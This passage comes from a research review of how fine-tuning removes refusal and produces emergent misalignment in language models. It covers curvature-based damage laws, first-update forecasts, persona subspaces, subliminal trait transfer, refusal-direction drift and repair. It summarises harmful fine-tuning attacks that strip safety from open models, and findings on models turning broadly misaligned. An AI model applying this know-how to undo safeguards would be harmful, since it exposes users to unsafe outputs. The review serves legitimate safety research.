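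They also did not find a reproducible internal transition like the one Turner and colleagues had reported. After the spike near step 200 in the first phase, the direction of the adapter's movement fluctuated throughout the later phases, whether the model was becoming more or less aligned. The experiments used one model and mainly one dataset, so they don't rule out such transitions in other models or datasets, but they do show that a single sharp turn in the weights is a poor general test for the onset of misalignment.

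### Careful settings do not bind an attacker

Gentle training settings can help a careful developer preserve refusal, but they offer little protection against an attacker who has access to the weights and can choose other settings. Kim and colleagues tested ten examples, first used in 2023, that train a model to be completely obedient without containing explicitly harmful content. The unsafe rate was 45.77% with the default settings and 0% with the best settings.

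Hossain and colleagues gave the attacker that choice, and none of their 21 open models resisted every attack. When they dropped their limit on how much ability a model could lose, the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B scored 18% on a general knowledge test, down from 59%. Such a model may comply with harmful requests without being able to give much useful help, so a high harm score needs a check on general ability. The high scores for all 21 models came from attacks that kept most of the models' ability, so incoherence can't explain them.

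Moderate training settings do not always preserve safety, even when the training is meant to improve it. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) trained models to resist harmful requests in several languages, but the models became easier to attack. Learning rates from 0.0002 down to 0.00001 produced no overall improvement in safety, and training all the weights instead of LoRA adapters did not solve the problem.

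A company that runs the fine-tuning itself has more control. When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's service, harm fell below its original level. They suspect that OpenAI added safeguards during training or when the model answered, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of fine-tuning alone.

### Step counts restated as distance

These objections do not refute the claim that harmful data can quickly remove refusal. The claim holds across several models, learning rates and judges, and with both full fine-tuning and LoRA. Incoherent replies also probably do not explain the 2023 result, because a reply had to fulfil the harmful request to earn the top score from GPT-4.

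The exact number of steps is much less certain. For three fine-tuning runs on Llama-2-7B-Chat, the table shows the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate, which is a rough limit on how far a typical weight could have moved.

| Training data | Steps | Learning rate | Rough limit on movement | Harmful replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples (Qi and colleagues, 2024) | 6 | 0.00002 | 0.00012 | 87.9% |
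| 10 harmful examples (Qi and colleagues, 2023) | 5 | 0.00005 | 0.00025 | 50.0% |
| Dolly, default settings (Kim and colleagues) | about 900 per epoch | 0.00002 | 0.018 per epoch | 16.0% |

The judges differed, and the limit for Dolly is loose because many updates cancel out. But even if its updates were pure noise, a typical weight would have moved about 0.0006 in one epoch, more than twice the limit for the five-step run. Distance is therefore useful for comparing runs on the same data, but not for ranking the danger of different data. Fraser and colleagues found the same when they kept the questions and settings unchanged but trained a model on its own answers. It became far less harmful than a model trained on the datasets' original answers.

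Claims about ordinary data most need restating. For example, Guo and colleagues' 25-step result applies to full fine-tuning at their learning rate but not to LoRA. The late onset of emergent misalignment is only partly affected by this problem, because the order of two events within one run does not depend on how far each step moves the weights, although the exact onset step, such as step 8 or step 36, does. Zhang and colleagues found that misalignment follows training loss across different learning-rate schedules, which suggests that the loss reached would be a better measure of dose than step count for emergent misalignment.

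Researchers have not settled which measure of distance between the original and fine-tuned models they should report. In *RL's Razor* (2025), the KL divergence between the two models scored 0.96 as a predictor of forgotten abilities, where 1 would be perfect, while measures of weight change scored 0.34 to 0.58. But *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found that greater divergence went with more forgetting on one dataset and often with less on another. Each of its comparisons used only six runs.

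Still, divergence puts very different settings on one scale. Across 48 combinations of data, learning rate and training method in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), most runs had a divergence between 0.02 and 0.3 per token. Older results are often impossible to convert to such a scale. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) compared its own fine-tuning attacks with earlier ones and found a study that reported extensive attacks without giving the number of examples, the batch size or the number of steps.

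## Whether the damage starts at the first update or builds up through curvature

Two training runs can reduce a model's safety by the same amount in different ways. In one, the first gradient already points toward worse behaviour, and every update adds to the damage. In the other, the first update is harmless, but the gradient changes direction as the weights change, and later updates do the harm. Developers who screen training data by its gradients before a run can't catch this second kind of harm, because they check the gradients only at the starting weights.

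In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue that the damage builds up through curvature, mainly when the training data is ordinary. Nadaf measured the first update directly and found an immediate effect on misalignment. The two results concern different quantities and different training data, so they conflict less than they seem to.

### How a harmless first step could still lead to damage

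Ordinary fine-tuning often makes a model less safe, which would be surprising if its updates were random. A model with seven billion weights can move in so many directions that a random update would almost entirely miss any small set of them. If safety depended on 1,000 directions, a random update would put only about one seven-millionth of its squared length into them.

To explain why, Springer and colleagues first define damage. They take a set of ideal answers for one skill, such as refusing harmful requests, and count damage as the fall in the average log-probability of those answers. They also assume that the starting model $\theta^*$ reproduces the ideal answers perfectly. The damage $D$ then equals the KL divergence between the starting model and the fine-tuned one on that skill's prompts. For a small change in the weights, $\Delta\theta$,

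$$D \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^{\top} F\, \Delta\theta$$

Here $F$ is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the model's output probabilities respond to changes in the weights. There is no term proportional to $\Delta\theta$, because a model at its optimum has zero slope in every direction. The few eigenvectors of $F$ with very large eigenvalues span the sensitive subspace. Doubling the distance moved inside this subspace quadruples the damage, while movement outside it does almost none.

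The next part of the argument concerns the path. Let $g$ be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the start and $H$ the matrix of its second derivatives. In gradient flow, an idealization of training as infinitely many tiny steps, the weights after time $t$ have moved by

$$\theta(t) - \theta^* = -t\,g + \tfrac{t^2}{2}\,Hg + \dots$$

Time $t$ is the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. The term $-tg$ is motion in a straight line. The term with $Hg$ describes how the gradient changes as the weights move, which bends the path.

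Springer and colleagues assume that $g$ has almost no component in the sensitive subspace but that $Hg$ does have one. If $\gamma$ is the size of that component, weighted by $F$, the weighted distance moved inside the subspace is about $\gamma t^2/2$. The damage is half the square of this distance:

$$D \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{\gamma t^2}{2}\right)^2 = \tfrac{\gamma^2 t^4}{8}$$

They call this a quartic scaling law, and they state it as a lower bound on the damage early in training.

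A made-up loss with two weights behaves the same way. Let $L(x,y) = -x - cxy$, where $x$ affects only the new task and $y$ also affects refusal, and start at $x = y = 0$. The gradient there is $(-1, 0)$, so the first update changes $x$ but not $y$. Once $x$ has grown, raising $y$ also lowers the loss, at a rate of $cx$. After training for time $t$, $x$ is approximately $t$ and $y$ is approximately $ct^2/2$. If the damage to refusal is $\lambda y^2/2$, it grows approximately as $\lambda c^2t^4/8$, and a developer who checked only the first gradient would miss it.

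### What a fourth power would look like

From step 10 to step 40, a quantity proportional to $t^4$ grows 256-fold, and one proportional to $t^2$ grows 16-fold. The table sets damage at step 40 to 100 in both cases and assumes a constant learning rate.

| Step | Damage growing as $t^2$ | Damage growing as $t^4$ |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.6 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 6.3 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 25 | 6.3 |
| 40 | 100 | 100 |

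Fourth-power growth is smooth, but on a graph it would look like no change followed by a collapse. Springer and colleagues propose that it explains the sudden failures other researchers have reported.

Learning-rate warmup can also make damage grow roughly as the fourth power of the step count, without any effect from curvature. During a linear warmup, the accumulated learning rate $t$ grows roughly as the square of the step count, so damage that grows as $t^2$ grows roughly as the fourth power of the step count. A test of the quartic law therefore has to plot damage against $t$, because quartic growth in a plot against steps could come from warmup alone.

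Attack success rates are also the wrong quantity to plot when testing the quartic law, which concerns a KL divergence. They can rise slowly at first even when the log-odds of a harmful answer do not. In the six-step run by Qi and colleagues on 100 harmful examples, the log-odds rose fastest at the start, by 2.9 over the first two steps, 2.4 over the next two and 0.8 over the last two. This is consistent with the view of Springer and colleagues, who expect harmful data to overlap with the sensitive subspace immediately and apply the quartic law only to data that doesn't.

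They report that refusals by Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo dropped sharply within five gradient steps of training on ordinary data, a finding they attribute to a 2024 paper by He, Xia and Henderson. They add that Fraser and colleagues found a consistent result, but Fraser and colleagues tested their models once per epoch, far too rarely to locate a drop within five steps. The closest available measurement is from Qi and colleagues' SAMSum run, where most of the damage from training on chat summaries had appeared by step 10.

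A drop that early would also not fit the law well. The law's distinctive feature is a slow start, and a collapse within five steps leaves very few steps for one. The law doesn't rule out such a collapse, because it has no fixed time scale and a large enough $\gamma$ could put the steep part before step 5.

### Gaps between the proof and a real run

The proof depends on several idealizations, and some of them remove the effects in dispute. The most important is that the starting model is perfect. A real chat model still gives some probability to harmful answers, so its safety can have a nonzero slope at the starting point, and damage can then begin in proportion to $t$. Springer and colleagues give a weaker assumption in an appendix, but it also rules out a nonzero slope.

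Gradient flow is another idealization, since real runs take finite steps on noisy batches, usually with Adam. Adam's first update keeps little more than the sign of each gradient entry, which changes the gradient's direction as well as its length. The update can therefore have a component in the sensitive subspace even when the gradient has none.

The law also holds only for small $t$, where its proof has a gap. The proof subtracts an error term proportional to $t^3$, which is larger than $t^4$ when $t$ is small. In the period the law is meant to describe, the guaranteed minimum can therefore be negative, which rules nothing out.

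That gap can be closed in the extreme case where the first gradient lies in the null space of $F$, so that $D$ has no $t^2$ term. $D$ cannot start with a $t^3$ term either, because extending the path backwards in time would then make $D$ negative on one side of $t=0$, and a KL divergence is never negative. The damage must therefore start at the fourth order or later, though the fourth-order coefficient need not be $\gamma^2/8$.

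Even a little overlap brings back the $t^2$ term, which dominates at the very start. If the overlap alone moves the weights inside the subspace at a weighted speed $a$, curvature contributes as much distance as the overlap at $t = 2a/\gamma$. The main question for ordinary data is whether that happens at step 2 or step 200. Springer and colleagues did not compute $\gamma$ for any model, because the second derivatives required too much computation.

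Their experiments test other parts of the argument. They estimated $F$ from 100 safe answers and found that a few eigenvalues were much larger than the rest. Part of this pattern comes from the method, since a matrix built from 100 gradients has at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues regardless of how the model stores its safety training. The sharp decline among the largest eigenvalues is better evidence.

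They also fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B on seven datasets and computed $\Delta\theta^{\top} F \Delta\theta$, which measures how much the final weight change overlaps with the sensitive directions. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored the models' replies to 520 harmful requests from 1 to 5 for harm. With full fine-tuning, bad medical advice, risky financial advice and openly harmful data produced high overlap, and the harm scores were between 3.65 and 4.51, compared with 1.24 and 1.11 before training. Chat summaries, random Alpaca examples and school maths problems produced lower overlap.

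However, overlap did not always match harm. The maths problems raised Qwen's score to 3.42, close to the 3.78 from risky financial advice. A set of Alpaca examples chosen for their danger raised both models' scores to about 3.7, although its overlap was not unusual. With LoRA the relationship was unclear, and two of the ordinary datasets left Llama's score at 1.10, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that degradation is unavoidable.

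More importantly, all these measurements come from the end of training. A run whose first gradient overlapped with the sensitive subspace would also finish with high overlap. The experiments support a link between sensitive directions and harm, but they don't test whether the training path bends or whether damage grows as $t^4$.

### What the first update already does

Nadaf tested the starting point itself, for emergent misalignment in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. If $M$ is the log-probability margin between the bad and the good answer to a test question, and $L$ is the fine-tuning loss, the forecast for that question is

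$$R = \big\langle \nabla M(\theta_0),\; -\operatorname{sign}\nabla L(\theta_0)\big\rangle$$

The second factor is the direction of Adam's first update. A positive $R$ means this update makes the bad answer more likely relative to the good one.

Nadaf computed $R$ for insecure code and for the same code presented as educational material, over 75 groups of questions. $R$ was higher for the insecure version on average and in 69% of the groups. Since the code was identical, the difference must come from the apparent intent of the request. In a separate test, adding a framing that made the bad behaviour unsurprising lowered the forecast $R$ by slightly more than the average difference between the two versions, while a scrambled framing of the same length had about a tenth of the effect. Nadaf did not check whether the framing also reduced misalignment by the end of training.

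The forecast held up fairly well over the run. Nadaf fine-tuned on each dataset and measured the margin again at six checkpoints. Across question groups, the correlation between $R$ and the later movement of the margin was between 0.77 and 0.80. The slope was $1.57\times10^{-6}$ at step 20 and $1.60\times10^{-6}$ at step 375. Movement proportional to the number of steps would have increased the slope about 19-fold, so the part of the movement that the first update forecasts was essentially complete by step 20.

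A fourth-power curve, or even a straight line, over the whole run would not produce that result. But the slopes start at step 20, so before then the margin could have moved evenly from the first update, or started slowly and then moved quickly.

The evidence that the first update pushes the model specifically toward misalignment is weaker. The effects of insecure and educational code differed by only about 7% of the effect they shared. The update also aligned more closely with the margin's gradient, as measured by cosine, for benign chat data than for insecure code.

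| Direction of the update | Cosine with the margin's gradient |
|---|---|
| Insecure code with the link between prompts and answers destroyed | 0.0316 |
| Benign chat | 0.0233 |
| Insecure code | 0.0192 |
| Random direction | 0.0000029 |

Every real dataset therefore pushed the margin the wrong way at the first update, thousands of times more strongly than a random direction would. This is evidence against treating fine-tuning updates as random, which Springer and colleagues also reject. It also casts doubt on their assumption that the initial overlap is near zero. However, the margin's gradient and their sensitive subspace are different objects, and a cosine of 0.02 might count as near zero if $\gamma$ is large.

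The correlations have a similar weakness because they compare questions within a run. Nadaf found that they mostly reflect which questions have margins that move easily. The average margin also rose after training on educational code. A forecast can therefore show which questions' margins will move without showing which dataset will cause harm.

The sampled answers did not match the gradients either. A judge marked 1.8% to 5.2% of the 400 replies per run as misaligned after training on insecure code and 4.5% to 8.0% after training on educational code, the reverse of the expected order. The weight changes of three finished models with clear broad misalignment also matched the margin's gradient five to seven times less closely than a first step on insecure code did. The first update therefore seems to be a poor guide to the overall direction of training. All these measurements come from one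 14-billion-parameter model, trained with LoRA, in which broad misalignment was weak.

Nadaf's curvature measurements are consistent with the quartic law. They describe how a behavioural loss grows with distance from the starting weights, and the exponent was 2.001 along directions linked to misalignment and 2.002 along random ones. The method could have detected a higher power, since it gave 4.00 on a test case built to have an exponent of 4. The quartic law also assumes an exponent of 2 for distance. Its fourth power appears only when the distance itself grows as $t^2$, and Nadaf did not measure how distance grows with $t$.

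The directions linked to misalignment had about seven times the total curvature of a matched random set, and that curvature was concentrated in fewer directions. This resembles part of Springer and colleagues' theory, which requires a few directions with unusually high curvature, although their Fisher matrix comes from safe answers.

### A persona that exists before training

An early start is easier to explain if the model already contains something that fine-tuning could build on to produce bad behaviour. Nadaf looked for such a structure before any harmful training. He gave the model the same response under two system prompts, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as cautious. Because the response was identical, the difference in the model's internal activations reflected only the description of the speaker.

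Nadaf repeated this in four subjects, including medicine and code, and reduced each set of differences to four main directions. The subspaces overlapped by 0.513 on average, where 1 is complete overlap and random subspaces would score 0.0008. The model apparently represents a reckless speaker in much the same way in each subject.

Removing this shared subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%. Removing a random subspace of the same size left it at 27.5%. Nadaf also added the subspace's direction to the original model's activations, without fine-tuning. As the strength increased, the rate of misaligned answers rose from 0.0% to 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and 45.4%, and almost all the answers remained coherent. A random direction of the same length had no effect.

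These experiments make a fast start plausible, because pushing the model along a direction it already has is enough to misalign it. They don't show when misalignment begins, since one intervention lasted for the entire run and the other involved no training. Removing the subspace during training also stopped the model from giving the narrow bad advice in its training data, and its adherence to that behaviour fell from 0.902 to zero. The removal may therefore have blocked the model's ability to play a bad character of any kind. Removing the subspace from an already misaligned model while it generated answers eliminated only 36% of the misalignment, so other parts of the model probably contribute.

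Springer and colleagues say that defences which keep updates out of sensitive directions fail because the training path later bends back into them. In a third experiment, Nadaf filtered the persona subspace out of the weight gradients at every update, and 26.6% of answers were misaligned, compared with 26.7% without the filter. Because the filter was always active, a later bend into the blocked directions can't easily explain why it failed. Training more likely reached the same behaviour through other changes to the weights. However, the blocked subspace was not the one defined by the Fisher matrix, and a filter built from that matrix might work differently.

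### The first hundred updates in subliminal learning

Neither study tracked individual updates between the first and the twentieth. The closest record is of a different phenomenon, subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a teacher model's hidden trait by training on data the teacher wrote, even though the data has no visible connection to the trait. For instance, a teacher told to love owls can pass on that preference through lists of numbers.

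Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, recorded the first 100 AdamW updates of students trained on such lists. They took a reading of the owl preference from the probabilities of fixed answers, with the starting value set to zero. At each step they also measured whether the actual update pointed toward a higher reading. Path length in the table is the sum of the lengths of all 100 updates.

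| Teacher | Student | Reading at step 25 | Reading at step 100 | Path length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | +0.91 | +3.26 | 23.7 |
| Llama | Qwen | +1.82 | +1.67 | 23.6 |
| Gemma | Qwen | +2.59 | +1.68 | 21.7 |
| Llama | Llama | +1.11 | +1.22 | 24.6 |
| Qwen | Llama | −2.88 | −2.73 | 26.5 |
| Gemma | Llama | −0.54 | −1.32 | 25.1 |
| Gemma | Gemma | +1.35 | +3.65 | 28.3 |
| Qwen | Gemma | +0.56 | +0.33 | 27.8 |
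| Llama | Gemma | +0.81 | +0.52 | 30.2 |

The early readings predicted the later ones poorly. Gemma's data had moved the Qwen student almost three times as far toward owls as Qwen's own data had by step 25, but only about half as far by step 100. The path lengths were similar, so the students trained on another model's data were not simply learning less. Between steps 25 and 100, the average update pointed away from the trait in five of the six runs with mismatched models and toward it in all three runs with matching models.

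So a path can change direction substantially within a hundred updates, as Springer and colleagues suppose, but here the turn usually carried the model away from the hidden trait. When the models matched, the movement did not accelerate. Four times as many steps multiplied the owl-preference reading by 3.6 for Qwen, 2.7 for Gemma and 1.1 for Llama. Steady movement would have multiplied it by 4, and movement growing as $t^2$ by 16. This is some evidence that the change starts immediately when the data carries a trait the student can recognize, although the reading measures owl preference rather than movement in a sensitive subspace.

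Each combination had only one run, and the pattern did not hold for a more dangerous trait. When the teacher was malicious, the Gemma student had a reading of −0.54 at step 100 when trained on Gemma's own data and +1.54 when trained on Llama's.

Liu and colleagues also tested which training examples cause the student to change. They scored each example by how much more probability the student assigned it under the teacher's biased prompt than under neutral ones. Across 1,000 individual examples, this score correlated at only 0.05 to 0.27 with the effect of a single update. They then sorted the data into ten groups by score and trained a student on each. A group's average score correlated at 0.77 to 0.85 with how far its student had moved after 200 steps.

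Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to a weak signal that accumulates over many updates. That is probably part of the reason, but the comparison also switches from single examples to averages over about 700 of them, and averaging removes noise even without any training. The low correlations don't contradict Nadaf's high ones, because Nadaf asked which test questions would change, while Liu and colleagues asked which training examples would change them.

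### A slow start without a bend

Damage can also begin at the first update and still speed up, even if the path never bends toward a sensitive subspace. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, derive a formula for the change in an alignment score $S$, the probability that the model gives an acceptable answer. Their simplest version treats an answer as a single token and assumes that training on one token does not spill over to others:

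$$\Delta S \approx \eta\, S(1-S)\Big[(a-b)\cdot p \;-\; S\sum_i a_i^2 \;+\; (1-S)\sum_i b_i^2\Big]$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $p$ is the distribution of answers in the training data, and $a$ and $b$ are the model's own distributions over acceptable and unacceptable answers. The term with $p$ is the driving force, which pushes $S$ down if the training answers resemble the model's unacceptable ones. The remaining terms are the rebound force, which pulls a well-aligned model back toward misalignment and a misaligned model back toward alignment. The rebound force is stronger when the model concentrates its probability on a few answers.

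If every acceptable answer is "No", every unacceptable answer is "Yes", and the training data contains only "Yes", the formula reduces to $\Delta S = -2\eta S^2(1-S)$. The score falls by $0.038\eta$ per step when $S$ is 0.98 and by $0.256\eta$ when it is 0.80, almost seven times as fast. The decline starts at once and accelerates because softmax probabilities change slowly near 0 and 1.

The formula also shows how the curvature proof depends on assuming a perfect starting model. As $S$ approaches 1, the factor $S(1-S)$ approaches zero and so does the immediate damage. In a perfect model, only higher-order effects would remain. In a real model with 0.3% or 2% of its probability on harmful answers, the immediate damage is small but may or may not be larger than the effect of curvature.

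Huang and colleagues extend the formula to whole answers by adding a kernel, a matrix that describes how much training on one piece of text changes the predictions for another. They assume that the kernel's relative structure stays roughly stable during fine-tuning. This excludes only some of the bending that Springer and colleagues describe, because the gradient still changes as the model's errors on the training data shrink.

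To test whether narrow answers are less stable, they trained base versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B on four sets of safe replies, ranging from one fixed template to a wide variety of styles. They then trained the models on harmful answers or on Alpaca. When they compared models at the same level of safety, those trained on narrower replies lost it faster. The loss under Alpaca is more informative, because data unrelated to safety should do little to drive the change.

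In a further test, Huang and colleagues trained models toward a behaviour, reversed the training until the score returned to near its original level, and then trained toward the behaviour again. Models with longer initial training moved faster the second time. Two models can therefore have almost the same score and still react differently to the same first updates. They did not measure either force directly, and describe the experiments as consistent with the theory.

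### Movement first, damage later

Part of the disagreement may come from treating weight changes and damage to behaviour as one event. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, tracked both while fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on 5,000 ordinary examples from Dolly. They first trained separate copies of the model on harmful data and used the resulting weight changes as danger directions. Moving the original weights further along such a direction made the model steadily less safe.

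During the ordinary fine-tuning, the weights moved along the danger directions from the start. Early on, this movement went from 0 to 6.0, while a safety score fell only from about 5.0 to 4.0. The movement then slowed, and the score dropped below 1.0. So the drift did not accelerate, but most of the damage still came late, as expected from the quartic law.

Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had left its safety basin. However, some of the early movement may have little to do with danger. They used supervised fine-tuning to make the danger directions and preference training to make the safety direction, along which the weights hardly moved. Any two supervised runs may share some movement because they train in the same way.

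### An experiment that would decide

An informative test would save the model after each of the first 50 updates, using a constant learning rate, several seeds and three kinds of data: harmful answers, insecure code and ordinary instructions. At each step it would measure the KL divergence on refusals, movement within a sensitive subspace fixed in advance, and a margin for broad misalignment. On a log-log plot, the KL divergence would rise with a slope of 2 if the updates overlapped with that subspace from the start, and with a slope of 4 if curvature bent them into it. The KL divergence from the starting model can't rise with a slope of 1, so testing whether that model was at an optimum would need a separate measure, such as the fall in the log-probability of a fixed set of ideal refusals. Running the test with both plain gradient descent and Adam would separate the predicted effect of curvature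 from the effects of the optimizer.

The slopes alone might be hard to interpret, because damage in the first few steps could be too small to measure accurately. Researchers could test the cause more directly with a second comparison. They would repeat the first update without recomputing the gradient, so that the weights move in a straight line, and compare the result with a model trained normally over the same distance. If the straight path caused most of the damage that normal training does, the first gradient was already harmful. If it left refusal intact while normal training destroyed it, the harm came from changes in the gradient along the way. The answer could well differ between the three kinds of data. The straight-path model would also need a check on general ability, since repeating one update too many times would eventually break any model.

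## How much of the model's inside is rewritten, and how easily it is undone

Llama-2 lost most of its refusals in six gradient steps, but a change that fast could come from either a small or a large adjustment inside the model. To find out which, researchers look at activations, the lists of numbers that each layer of the network passes to the next. Some check whether activations change before behaviour does, which could give a developer early warning. Others test how much of the original safety training survives, for instance by trying to restore refusals.

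### A burst of change in the first twenty steps

Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology*, fine-tuned four models with LoRA and saved a checkpoint every five steps up to step 50. Three were base models (TinyLlama-1.1B, Gemma-3-1B and Mistral-7B), and the fourth, Phi-3-mini, already had chat training. They trained each model on answers that people had preferred for being helpful, answers preferred for being harmless, or a mixture of the two, and used no harmful data.

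At each checkpoint they gave the model 250 prompts of one kind and recorded the activations at the last token of each prompt. Each prompt's activations are a point in a space with more than a thousand dimensions, so 250 prompts make a cloud of points. Persistent homology describes the shape of the cloud by joining every pair of points within a certain distance of each other, then gradually raising that distance. As the distance grows, separate clumps merge, and chains of points close into loops, which later fill in. The method records the distances at which each clump or loop appears and vanishes. If two checkpoints give very different lists of distances, the cloud has changed shape between them.

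Within the first 50 steps, the change in the cloud's shape sped up and then slowed down. Malhotra and colleagues also measured how fast the models' next-token probabilities changed. Each table cell gives the step at which the internal change was fastest, then the step at which the output change was fastest.

| Model | Helpful answers | Harmless answers | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 15, 20 | 20, 20 | 20, 20 |
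| Phi-3-mini | 10, 15 | 5, 10 | 5, 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 5, 10 | 10, 10 | 5, 10 |

The model's internals changed fastest one checkpoint before its outputs did in five of the nine runs, and at the same checkpoint in the other four. Checkpoints were five steps apart, so a lead of one checkpoint could mean anything from almost no steps to almost ten. Comparing when each change was fastest also can't show which began first. Because of these two limitations, the result only weakly supports an early-warning system.

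The burst didn't depend on any visible change in refusal. The three base models refused about 2% to 3% of harmful prompts throughout. Phi-3-mini began to refuse more, eventually between 8% and 40%, so the experiment doesn't show any model losing refusals.

Malhotra and colleagues also found that the bursts looked much the same whatever the training data, in runs repeated with three random seeds on three of the models. The p-values for a difference between the kinds of data were 0.92 for Gemma, 0.93 for Mistral and 0.998 for TinyLlama. These are oddly high, since chance alone would spread them evenly between 0 and 1. A likely reason is that the runs used the same three seeds for every kind of data. If the seed affects a run more than the data does, the three groups will look more alike than randomly mixed groups would. The test could therefore have missed a small effect of the data.

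Part of the burst may come from LoRA's effective learning rate, which rises early in a run. Much simpler measures, such as how far the centre of the cloud had moved, showed the same rise and fall, and in Gemma two of them had fallen back almost to their lowest values by about step 35. Almost any LoRA fine-tune might produce such a burst. If so, a developer could not conclude from a burst that safety was at risk.

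### Drift in the refusal direction

The refusal direction, a direction in the activations that tracks whether a model will refuse, is a more specific measure. Du, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, computed it at each layer by subtracting the average activations for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones and scaling the result to length one. They recomputed it during training and took its cosine with the original direction. A cosine of 1 means the direction hasn't turned.

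They fine-tuned chat versions of Llama-2, Llama-3 and Qwen2 on reasoning problems mixed with ordinary instructions. The direction turned in all three models over ten epochs, most sharply in the first. One epoch was 16,659 examples, which is about 130 steps in batches of 128 or about 1,040 in batches of 16. The turn in the first epoch could therefore have happened within the first few dozen steps or well after them.

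Du and colleagues suggest that the high loss at the start of fine-tuning causes large updates and so a sharp drift. But a high loss doesn't make Adam's first updates larger, so the drift may instead be sharp because the early gradients point in more similar directions.

To test whether the drift does harm, they penalized changes in how far the activations extend along the original direction. The table gives attack success rates averaged over six sets of harmful requests, four of which use jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals).

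| Model | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | Light penalty throughout | Strong penalty first, then none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 6.1% | 61.2% | 28.8% | 20.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.7% | 71.3% | 62.7% | 37.9% |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.9% | 69.1% | 36.3% | 33.5% |

Protecting the direction early and then running ordinary fine-tuning in full worked better than protecting it lightly throughout. But the protected phase lasted about four epochs for the Llama models and about sixteen for Qwen2, which is at least several hundred steps. The penalty that protects the direction also restricts other changes to the activations, so the turning of the direction may be partly a symptom of the damage rather than its cause.

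*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) reports measurements from closer to the start of training. Chopra fine-tuned the chat version of Gemma-3-1B on four tasks and compared its activations with the original model's. One comparison used ordinary cosine similarity, and the other used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents activations as a short list of active features chosen from many thousands. People can often recognize what a feature stands for, such as legal disclaimers or computer code.

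After 2,000 examples, the activations in a late layer still had a cosine similarity of 0.96 to 0.98 with the originals, but the features' similarity had fallen to between 0.56 and 0.71. Between 59% and 81% of the features' drop had happened by the first checkpoint, at 400 examples, or at most 100 steps. In a shorter run that taught the model to call software tools, the features' similarity fell to 0.87 after 50 examples, or at most 13 steps.

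These measures probably detect the same shift with different sensitivity. A feature switches off completely when its input falls below a threshold, so a slight turn in the activations can considerably change which features are active. A cosine of 0.96 is also a bigger change than it sounds, since it corresponds to an angle of 16 degrees. Either way, fine-tuning on harmless data can noticeably change a model's internals within about a dozen steps, so internal change alone is not evidence that the model has lost its safety behaviour.

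Some internal measures detect changes that behavioural tests miss. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* tracked a feature that responds to the speech of morally questionable characters. When only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, this feature was clearly more active than before fine-tuning, but tests found no misalignment. Misalignment appeared only when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The feature is therefore more sensitive than the tests, but the paper compared finished models trained on different mixtures, so it doesn't show that the feature rises before misalignment appears within a single run.

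### What survives a hundred harmful examples

Lee and colleagues examined the internals of six models after 75 fine-tuning steps on 100 harmful examples. By then the models refused at most 6% of harmful requests, down from more than 90%.

The researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones using the original model's activations, then applied the same probe to the damaged model. Its score was how often it ranked a harmful prompt above a harmless one, so guessing would score 50%. Across 72 combinations of model, layer and run, the probe scored between 75% and 99.5%. A classifier that used only the words in the prompts scored about 84%, and the probe scored higher in 67 of the 72 combinations.

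Most of what survived is a distinction the models had already learned in pretraining. Three base models with no safety training separated the same prompts almost as well, scoring 91% to 94% compared with 95% to 98% for the chat models built from them. The result therefore doesn't show that the safety training survived and was merely unused. Fine-tuning also shifted the probe's scores as a whole while leaving much of their order intact, so the original cut-off classified no more than 60% of prompts correctly in 49 of the 72 cases.

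In a second test, Lee and colleagues checked whether the damaged model could still produce a refusal. They ran the original and damaged models side by side on the same text and, at one layer, replaced the damaged model's activations with the original's, both for the prompt and for every token of the answer. With the replacement at layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B, the damaged model refused at most 5% of harmful requests. At layer 15 it refused 77% to 91%, close to the original model's 92% to 96%. Activations from a harmless prompt had almost no effect.

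Although fine-tuning had also changed the later layers, they could still turn the original activations into a refusal, so training had evidently not erased refusal from the whole network. However, the original model's activations at layer 15 may already contain the decision to refuse, which would explain much of this result. Restoring only the refusal direction recovered little of the refusal behaviour in this model, so the damage extends beyond that direction.

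Lee and colleagues tried freezing the layers that this test identifies as a defence. Fine-tuning on a hundred harmful examples still brought refusals close to zero in all six models, although one judge found the replies less harmful than without freezing. Training had changed the unfrozen layers instead, and the test now located the damage later in the network. Freezing did preserve refusals in some models when only a few of the examples were harmful, as might happen by accident. Different sets of changes can therefore switch off refusal, so it doesn't seem to depend on one fixed place that training has to overwrite.

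### Repair from a single example

If harmful fine-tuning had destroyed whatever produces refusals, a model would need substantial new safety training to recover. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) trained for ten epochs (ten steps) on a single example, a harmful request answered with a short refusal. The table gives attack success rates.

| Model | Original | After 100 harmful examples | After repair |
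|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
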